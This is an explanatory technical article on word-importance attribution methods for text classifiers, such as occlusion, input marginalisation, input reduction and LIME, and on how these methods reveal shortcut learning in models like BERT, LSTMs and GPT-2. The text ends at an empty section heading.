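# Word-importance attribution for text classifiers and the shortcuts it reveals

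## Text classifiers, word scores and shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Some classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, and others flag abusive comments under news articles. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given review was labelled negative. Word-importance attribution methods recover part of the reason by giving every word in the text a number, called its word score, for how much that word moved the prediction.

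People often compute word scores to debug classifiers. A classifier may label a film review correctly because the review names a certain actor, regardless of what the reviewer wrote about the film. In the Google Research blog post *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) describe such models as right for the "wrong" reasons. A decision rule like this is a shortcut, and it stops working once the data change.

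### From text to a probability

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a Google language model on which many classifiers are built, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may break into several. The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) adjusted during training. Attribution methods can therefore either delete a word from the text or slightly change the numbers in its embedding.

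With two classes, the network's last step produces one raw score, the logit f(x), where x stands for the whole sequence of embeddings. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the research paper behind the blog post, use the standard conversion into a probability:

p = σ(f(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The function σ is the sigmoid. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The curve flattens further out, so raising the logit from 6 to 8 only raises the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9997. A word that adds 2 to the logit can therefore have a large effect on the probability in one review and a negligible effect in another. Researchers compute word scores on both the logit and probability scales, and the choice can change the result. With more than two classes, the network outputs one logit per class, and the softmax function turns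 the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The networks in this literature come from a few families. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one token at a time and updates a running summary; a bidirectional LSTM makes one pass from each end. BERT-type models process all tokens together, so the vector for each word depends on the words on both sides of it. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict a chosen 15% of the tokens in ordinary text, usually after replacing them with a special mask token. Some attribution methods reuse that mask token to represent "no information". To classify text, BERT adds a special token at the front, and an output layer converts that token's final vector into logits. In GPT-type models, the vector for each token depends only on that token and those before it, and the output is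 a prediction of the next token.

BERT-type models are old and small by current standards, but shortcut research still relies on them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

### A language model as a classifier

A GPT-type model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. It has no separate outputs for labels such as "positive" and "negative", so to use it as a classifier, one writes a prompt that stops where the label should come and compares the logits of the label tokens there. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with GPT-2 in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. Their prompt contains a film review and two options, A for negative and B for positive, and they compute the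 prediction from the logits of "A" and "B" alone.

Write a and b for those two logits. The softmax over just these tokens is

p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

so the label-token logit difference, a − b, takes the place of f(x), and any method that works on an ordinary two-class classifier carries over. The difference has another convenient property. GPT-2 obtains its logits by multiplying its final vector z by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, which makes the difference equal to z · (W[A] − W[B]). Leaving normalisation aside, z is a sum of contributions from the network's components, so Eshuijs and colleagues can apply the same formula to a single component and see how far it pushes towards either label.

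Small mistakes in handling tokens can distort these results. Many models treat "yes" with a space in front as a different token from "yes" without one. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that in LLaDA and Dream, the version with the space is one token and the version without it is two, which would corrupt the comparison without producing an error message. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) add up the probabilities of every spelling of a label that appears among the ten most likely next tokens, then divide by the total for all labels. Longer labels need more work because two of them may begin with the same token. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange such labels in a tree of tokens and run the model several times to work through the branches.

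The resulting probabilities are often higher than the chance that the label is right. Dhar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on classification tasks with examples in the prompt, and their correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.2 percentage points to 4.5. Word scores are still valid despite this problem, because they describe the model's output. But if removing a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the chance that the label is right has not necessarily fallen by nine percentage points.

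### Four datasets that recur

- SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a collection of language benchmarks, list 67,000 training examples. The texts are short, about 20 tokens on average.
- IMDB consists of film reviews roughly ten times as long. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page offers 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training and as many for testing.
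- MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or is neutral to it. It has 393,000 training pairs, with premises from ten kinds of source, fiction and government reports among them.
- CivilComments consists of online comments with ratings for toxicity. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. They released nearly 2 million comments, and for 450,000 of them annotators also marked which identity groups the text mentions.

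### What a word score measures

A word score applies to one word in one text for one prediction. If a classifier labels the review "A dull film, though Eastwood is in it" negative, a positive score for "dull" means that the word pushed the classifier towards that label, and a negative score for "Eastwood" means that the name pushed it away. Some methods give only the size of the push, not its direction. When a name spans several tokens, their scores have to be combined. Eshuijs and colleagues tried both the sum and the maximum and found that the choice made little difference.

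Word scores show which words influenced a prediction, but not whether the prediction was justified. A classifier can reach the correct label mainly because of an actor's name, and it can misclassify "never a dull moment" because of "dull", even though that word is relevant to the task. The high score is accurate in both cases, and only someone who knows the task can tell that the name is poor evidence.

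How far a word "moved" the prediction also depends on the comparison. One method compares the text with a copy that lacks the word, another looks at tiny changes in the embedding, and their answers can differ widely. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which three methods were applied to the same BERT classifier's prediction for a sentence from SST-2. One gradient method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, a close variant gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier was using names could not have determined from these three results whether it was.

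### Correlation, reliance and failure

Suppose that 100 training reviews mention a certain actor and 90 of them are positive, while half of all reviews are positive. This is a correlation in the data, and it can be found by counting, without a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava formally define an attribute a as correlated with a label y if P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). In this example, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5.

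Whether such a correlation is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. The actor's name is irrelevant to telling what a reviewer thought of a film, but it would be fair evidence for predicting, before the premiere, how critics will receive it. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collected the data. The first kind can arise because some people make better films than others, and *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that a film-review classifier associated "Spielberg" with genuinely positive words. A dataset built from an actor's fan site would contain the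 second kind.

A trained classifier relies on the name if its output changes when the name is replaced with another and the rest of the review stays the same. Correlation in the data makes reliance possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the classifier can use other evidence in the review. Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs containing "never" as for other pairs. (If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are.) They point out that this figure alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI uses the word. When they removed ten suspicious features from the texts and checked the predictions, they confirmed reliance on nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not use cues for contradiction that BERT used. For film-review sentiment, the same procedure revealed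 correlations in the data but no reliance on any of them.

It is only partly clear why classifiers use some correlations and not others. Standard training minimises the average error on the training labels, and this objective does not favour the intended evidence over a cue that happens to predict the label. According to the survey, classifiers tend to rely on the cue when it is easier to learn or when the relevant features are noisier.

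A shortcut causes errors only on certain texts. A classifier that relies on an actor's name will do well on reviews of that actor's films as long as nine in ten are positive. Its errors will be on the negative reviews, and there would be more of them if the actor began to choose bad films. Even a rare cue can have a large effect. After Eshuijs and colleagues planted actor names in 0.3% of the training reviews, a misleading name cut GPT-2's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

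Word scores provide evidence only about how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. Counting how often words appear with each label is enough to find the correlation behind the shortcut. Measuring the failures it causes requires texts in which that correlation no longer holds.

### Why high test accuracy does not rule out a shortcut

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same correlations. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the consequence with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed position. Rules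 based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have passed the original test, and testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have distinguished them.

The actor's name is even harder to notice because it is rare. If 75 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews mention the actor and a tenth of those are negative, a classifier that misclassifies all of these negative reviews loses 0.03 percentage points of accuracy.

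A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score higher on ordinary test accuracy than one that relies on it less. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, Grunenwald and colleagues compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises features whose link with the label varies between groups of training data. In all nine, standard training was more accurate on held-out data with the training correlations intact, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but less accurate when the correlation was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Most classifiers will never face a shift as harsh as a complete reversal, so the consistency of these losses matters more than their size. A developer choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the more fragile classifier in every case.

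One remedy is to score the classifier separately on texts where a shortcut would cause errors. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training and test data, does this for CivilComments, where a classifier may treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The dataset includes harmless comments such as "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses". *WILDS* divides the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, and the score is the accuracy on the worst of the 16 resulting groups. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that standard training had the highest average accuracy of the methods it compared and the lowest accuracy on the worst group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) forms its groups for MNLI by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Such tests work well, but someone has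 to know beforehand which words to suspect. Much of the appeal of word scores is that they don't require such a list.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A word score can expose a shortcut only if it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as an actor's name, to label a review negative, scores that highlight "dull" instead of the name are unfaithful but plausible, because most readers expect "dull" to matter. Faithful scores would highlight the name, and the same readers would think they were a mistake.

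Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human opinion out of any test of faithfulness because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also distrust tests of whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

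They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than requiring perfection, because an explanation simplifies the model and a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. The degree may vary with the model, the task and even the individual text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring it as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Bastings and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know in advance which words should score highest.

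## Removing one word at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier used a word is to delete the word and run the classifier again. Occlusion, or leave-one-out, does this for each word of the text in turn:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A dull film, though Eastwood is in it" a logit of 2.0 for the negative label. Without "dull" the logit is −0.5, and without "Eastwood" it is 2.8. The word "dull" then scores 2.5 and "Eastwood" scores −0.8.

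*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces occlusion, the technique of removing one word at a time, to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and its name to a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus. Occlusion needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model one can query. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, uses it to show which words in an accident narrative support the predicted injury category. AISA treats a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word. This interpretation is often correct, but it fails when another word in the text carries the same information.

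### Choices that change the score

The formula leaves three things open: the scale on which f measures the output, the class whose output it is, and what "without" means.

If f is the probability instead of the logit, "dull" scores 0.50 and "Eastwood" −0.06 in the example above. With two classes, words within a text keep the same order, because a lower logit always means a lower probability, but comparisons between texts change, because the probability barely moves when the logit is high. A developer who ranks words from thousands of reviews by change in probability will therefore overlook words in the reviews on which the classifier was almost certain. Some researchers convert the probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the logit when there are two classes.

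*AISA* scores words for the predicted class, whereas *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores them for the correct class. The choice makes no difference when the classifier is right. When a two-class classifier is wrong, every sign flips, so a word that caused the error has a positive score for the predicted class and a negative one for the correct class. Using the correct class makes words that cause errors easy to find, but it requires labeled texts.

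The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it, but this shortens the text, moves every later word to a new position and may leave a broken sentence. The alternative is to replace the word with a baseline, a stand-in for "no information". This can be a vector of zeros, the padding token that fills up short texts, or the unknown token that stands for anything outside the vocabulary. BERT's mask token is another candidate, but Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) rejected it in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* because it never appears when a classifier is trained on its task.

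In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared three of these options on BERT classifiers. They removed the highest-scoring words one after another, up to a fifth of the text, and measured how high the classifier's probability stayed. A lower figure means the scores had picked out more influential words. On an NLI dataset, the figure was 0.25 for deletion, 0.28 for the padding token and 0.37 for the unknown token. However, Pham and colleagues argue that the test favours deletion because it also deletes words.

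### Film reviews and three recurrent networks

Li and colleagues applied occlusion to the original version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. The original version has five grades, from very negative to very positive. They trained three networks that process text one token at a time: a standard recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. On whole sentences, the RNN chose the right grade 45.3% of the time, the LSTM 50.1% and the bidirectional LSTM 52.6%, which was among the best results for this dataset at the time.

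Their measure starts from the loss, −log P(correct label), which is zero when the network is certain of the correct label and grows as that label's probability falls. The score of a word is the relative rise in loss when the word disappears:

score = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

(The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its tables use the sign given here.) A score of 1 means the loss doubled. Because the loss cannot be negative, the score cannot fall below −1, but it has no upper limit.

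To rank the vocabulary, Li and colleagues averaged each word's score over the test examples that contained it. "Masterpiece" came first for the bidirectional LSTM with a score of 104, followed by "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). It also came first for the LSTM, with 32. The highest-ranked word for the RNN was "pathetic", with only 8.3. Common sentiment words showed a similar pattern:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
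|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs focus better on words that express sentiment, presumably because their gates control which information passes on. But part of the gap may come from the measure, because dividing by the original loss produces very large scores when the network was already almost certain of the correct label. If removing "masterpiece" lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 104, whereas a fall from 0.60 to 0.21 gives a score of about 2. A more confident network will therefore tend to have higher scores even if it uses the same words.

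### Words whose removal helped

The negative scores are more useful for finding faults. A score of −0.90 means that removing the word cut the loss by 90%, for example by raising the probability of the correct label from 0.05 to 0.74. Li and colleagues listed the words with the lowest scores for each network. For the bidirectional LSTM, the lowest is "revelatory" (−0.90), from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The second is "lacks" (−0.88), from a positive review that says the film makes up in intelligence for what it lacks in originality. The fourth is "skip" (−0.83), from another positive review, "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

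Li and colleagues found four patterns in these errors:

- A sentiment word describes something in the film and not the film's quality. One review praises a film that "evokes shame among all who are party to it", and "happy" in "happy ending" can mislead a network in the same way.
- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The word belongs to something that is not the case, or to an ironic remark. One reviewer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this", and another begins a piece of mocking advice with "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film".
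- The word is in the half of a sentence that the writer concedes before or after making the main point. This explains "revelatory", and also "pleasing" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort".

In all four cases the network responded to the word's usual meaning and failed to account for how the word was used in the sentence. The errors were not limited to one network, since "skip" and "pleasing" appear on all three lists.

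The lists also contain words that fit none of the patterns. "Captivating" scored −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", a review with a positive label. This is probably because the scale has five grades, and the word may have pushed the network past the correct grade, "positive", to "very positive". Other entries resemble the actor's name in the earlier examples. In a very positive review of Jeremy Renner's performance as the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer, removing "dahmer" reduced the loss by 72% for the bidirectional LSTM and by 70% for the LSTM. The name was evidence against a very positive label for both networks, although it only identifies the role. One sentence cannot establish that the networks had a general rule about the name, but a developer could test for one.

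### The fewest words that flip a decision

Single-word scores do not reveal which phrases a decision rests on. Li and colleagues therefore also searched for the smallest set D of words whose removal changes the predicted label:

minimise |D| subject to label(text without D) ≠ label(text)

A 120-word review has 2^120 subsets of words, about 10^36, which is too many to try. Instead, a second network learned which words to keep or remove through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. If the label changed, the reward was 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed. Otherwise it was 0. A penalty for switching between "keep" and "remove" from one word to the next encouraged the network to delete whole phrases.

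They tested the search on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, in which guests had rated aspects such as service and location from 1 to 5. The classifier had to predict the rating for one aspect from a review that discussed several. In the sample reviews they printed, the search picked out phrases about that aspect. It worked better on a memory network, a model with attention over words and sentences, than on a bidirectional LSTM. For the LSTM, it had to delete more words, and some of the deleted passages were about other aspects.

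Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, and their accuracy figures make that plausible. The LSTM predicted only 29.8% of room ratings correctly, while a simple linear classifier based on pairs of adjacent words reached 41.1%. The LSTM may be using comments about location to predict room ratings, in which case deleting a passage about the location is a faithful explanation, even if it looks like a poor one. The search may also have failed, since it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of words.

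### Averaging over plausible substitutes

Deleting a word or replacing it with a baseline token can produce text unlike any in the classifier's training data. Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. The comma therefore appears to matter, but the unusual input may have caused the drop instead.

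Their alternative, input marginalisation, compares the word with other words that could have stood in its place. It takes four steps:

1. Replace the word with the mask token and have BERT assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a filler for the gap.
2. Put each candidate into the gap and run the classifier on the resulting text.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each by the probability that BERT gave the candidate.
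4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

In symbols, the average in the third step is

p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(y | x with candidate w) · p(w | rest of x)

where the sum runs over all candidates w. In the example, putting "not" in place of the comma cuts the classifier's probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002. The substitution therefore lowers the average by about 0.001.

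Input marginalisation changes the meaning of the score, because it compares a word with the words that might have taken its place. In a negative review, the word "bit" softened "disappointing". It received a score against the negative label because most of the possible replacements, such as "very", would have made the review harsher.

The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the substitute words. When Kim and colleagues used the standard BERT, "film" and "movie" received scores of 0.256 and 0.631 in film reviews, although neither word indicates whether a film is good. After further training on film reviews, BERT supplied better substitutes and the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. The classifier was the same both times, so the original scores partly reflected how poorly the standard BERT predicted reviewers' wording. Harbecke and Alt (2020) independently proposed a similar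 method, which samples likely replacements from a language model, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*.

A more basic difficulty concerns words that are easy to guess. Let q be the probability that BERT gives the original word, p the classifier's probability with that word in place, and r its average probability with the other candidates. The weighted average is then qp + (1 − q)r, and the drop in probability is

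p − [qp + (1 − q)r] = (1 − q)(p − r)

If BERT gives the original word a probability q of 0.98, the classifier's probability can fall by no more than 0.02, however much the classifier relies on the word. (On the log-odds scale, the word could still get a noticeable score if the classifier is very confident, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.98 is large.) Pham and colleagues found an example in a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gave both "stepping" and "stone" a probability of about 0.98, since each word is easy to predict from the other, and both scored near zero. Such cases are not rare. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, BERT's first guess for a missing word was the original word 49% of the time, with an average probability of 0.82.

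This is a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. If a review mentions Clint Eastwood, a language model can probably guess either name from the other, so both might score near zero even if the classifier relies heavily on the actor. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation does better overall than plain deletion.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to GPT-type models. These models only predict the next token, so they cannot fill a gap directly. The paper instead uses Bayes' rule to weight each candidate by how likely it is after the preceding text and by how likely it makes the rest of the prompt. Across eight small models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from context. The exceptions came mainly from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, where many tokens scored near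 zero even though they were hard to guess from context. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a token had no effect on the response or that the rest of the prompt already implied it.

### Removing the least important word, again and again

If occlusion gives unimportant words low scores, deleting those words should leave the ones the prediction depends on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which deletes the lowest-scoring word, recalculates the scores for the shorter text, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients, and they report that this selected the same words for removal as running the model without each word. They also explored several deletion orders at once to look for the shortest text that kept the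 prediction.

They used three tasks that each combine a short text with other material: questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), questions about a picture (VQA), and NLI (the SNLI dataset). They shortened only the question or the hypothesis, and what was left usually made no sense. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing", and the model still classified the pair as a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71. On average, confidence fell slightly for SQuAD and SNLI and rose for VQA.

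Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples from each task that the model had answered correctly. One group received the full texts and the other received the remnants.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full text (%) | Human accuracy, remnant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 |
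| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The SQuAD figures measure overlap with the correct answer, and the 1.5 words are an average over all three SNLI labels. The model still answered correctly on all the same remnants, because input reduction never changes its prediction. People did almost as well as before only on neutral pairs, probably because "neutral" is a natural answer when a remnant is uninformative. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a remnant and an equally short random selection of words from the same text, they chose each about equally often for SQuAD and SNLI.

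In one reduction, for example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph named the practice grounds of two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that identified the team in question, yet the model's confidence barely changed. Feng and colleagues argue that the low score for "Broncos" was accurate and revealed a fault in the model, which was answering without properly using the question. They think the underlying cause is overconfidence, since standard training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to its predictions on meaningless text.

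Single-word scores are harder to interpret when a model stays confident whatever the text contains, because even words it should need will get low scores. Removing a word can also abruptly change the scores of the remaining words. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", the word "advertisement" had the highest score after one deletion and the lowest after the next.

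Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models further to give uncertain answers on the remnants. The average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?". People's score on the SQuAD remnants rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The models' accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, and the same training on randomly shortened texts did not help.

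### Two words that do the same job

Even a model that responds sensibly to every deletion can produce misleading scores. Suppose a classifier's logit for "positive" is 3 if the review contains "great", "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. The review is "A great cast in a superb film".

| Words present | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| great and superb | 3 | 0.95 |
| superb only | 3 | 0.95 |
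| great only | 3 | 0.95 |
| neither | 0 | 0.50 |

Occlusion compares the first row with the second and third:

score(great) = 3 − 3 = 0

score(superb) = 3 − 3 = 0

Removing both words lowers the logit by 3, so together they account for the whole prediction. Each word still scores 0, because removing it alone doesn't change the logit. These scores are correct, but they don't mean that the classifier ignored the two words. The drop of 3 is due to an interaction, which is the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

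Input reduction would at least reveal one of the words. It could delete "great" first because that word scores 0, but "superb" would then score 3 and remain. The tie-breaking rule alone would determine which of the two was kept.

Shortcuts are prone to the same problem because a long review may name an actor several times. If one mention is enough to trigger the shortcut, removing any single mention changes nothing, so they all score 0. Removing every mention at once solves the problem, but only if the developer already suspects the name. The Shapley value is a word's average effect over all orders in which the words could be added to the text. It handles such cases even if the developer doesn't suspect the name, but it takes more computation.

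### Cost and use on language models

Occlusion takes n + 1 forward passes (runs of the model) for a text of n words, one for the full text and one for each version with a word removed. A typical SST-2 sentence takes about 21 runs, and an IMDB review takes about 200. For a 20-word sentence, also testing every pair of words would add 190 runs, and testing every subset would take over a million.

Input marginalisation takes far more computation, because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 candidates for each position. Kim and colleagues reduced the number to 791 on average by ignoring candidates with a probability below 0.00001, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A 20-token sentence still needs nearly 16,000 runs at this threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.001 left an average of 33 candidates per token, and the correlation was still 0.993.

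Companies often reach language models through an interface that returns only outputs, which rules out methods that need gradients. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied occlusion under this restriction, using the probabilities of label tokens to turn Qwen and Llama into classifiers. They made small changes to texts, such as typing errors, deleted words and translation into German and back, and checked whether the highest-scoring word stayed the same. It changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, 15% for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 8% for Llama with 70 billion. BERT and RoBERTa almost always kept the same label, so the word often changed when the label did not.

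The larger models were more stable, but Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from that of network type. They also warn that stable scores can be consistently misleading. By their estimate, explaining a prediction takes 64 times as much computation with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as with BERT, and 636 times as much with the largest Llama.

For long documents, researchers usually remove whole sentences or paragraphs and score each by the change in the log-probability of the model's original response. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation. In a GPT-type model, later tokens do not affect earlier ones, so the results for everything before the removed sentence can be kept in memory, which halves the work. *AttriBoT* also scores whole paragraphs first, then scores individual sentences only in the highest-scoring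 paragraphs, and it uses a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Together, these methods make occlusion more than 300 times faster while still identifying most of the passages that matter.

The paragraph step assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In one question-answering dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.97, so the assumption held well there. It would fail on a document that states the same fact in two paragraphs. Both would score near zero, like "great" and "superb", and the procedure could discard them before scoring their sentences.

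In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied occlusion to the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For each word of the reasoning, they removed the earlier words one at a time and checked whether the model's most likely next token changed. In one example, the most likely token was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Removing an earlier "and" reduced this to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most likely token at 12.1%. The two tokens were close to begin with, so a small change in probability was enough to reverse their order. When Jiang and colleagues asked the models whether removing a word that had changed the prediction would change the next word, the models often said that it would not.

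The number of runs in this analysis grows with the square of the reasoning's length, so 500 words of reasoning require about 125,000 runs. Jiang and colleagues therefore also used a version with fewer runs, which removes each word of the prompt once and measures the effect on the whole response. They then suppressed the most influential of the prompt words that the model had labelled irrelevant, and ran the model again. This improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by up to 8.9 percentage points. Suppressing the most influential word regardless of its label worked less well, because that word was often a number needed for the calculation.

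## Removing random groups of words: LIME and Shapley values

In the review "A great cast in a superb film", occlusion gave "great" and "superb" scores of 0, because either word alone kept the logit at 3. Removing random groups of words avoids this problem, since some groups will contain both words, and removing both drops the logit to 0. LIME and methods based on the Shapley value run the classifier on many shortened versions of a text and divide the changes in its output among the words.

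### LIME step by step

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which needs only a classifier's outputs, and used it to expose a newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. For a text with d distinct words, LIME takes five steps:

1. Draw a number s at random from 1 to d, choose s of the distinct words at random, and delete every occurrence of them. Do this n times (5,000 by default).
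2. Run the classifier on each shortened text and record the probability of the label.
3. Give each shortened text a weight, which is larger the closer the text is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words present, using at most K words.
5. Take the coefficients of this model as the word scores.

LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so an actor's surname counts as one feature even if the review repeats it five times. Repetition therefore doesn't hide the word's importance, as it does with occlusion.

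As a formula, let z be a list of d ones and zeros showing which words a shortened text still contains, f(z) the classifier's probability for that text, and g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d the linear model. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the n samples and π(z) is the weight. The penalty Ω(g) is 0 if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the remaining coefficients.

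The weight, or kernel, is

π(z) = exp(−D² / (2ν²)), with D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

Here D is the cosine distance between z and the original text's list of ones, and ν is the kernel width. (Ribeiro and colleagues write σ² where the software has 2ν².) The weight depends on how many words are missing, but not on which ones. At the default width of 0.25, a text of 20 distinct words has a weight of 0.995 with one word removed, 0.50 with ten removed and 0.008 with nineteen removed.

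A linear model cannot reproduce every classifier, even on variations of a single text. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the samples and showing the user the result along with the scores.

### Sample size and kernel width

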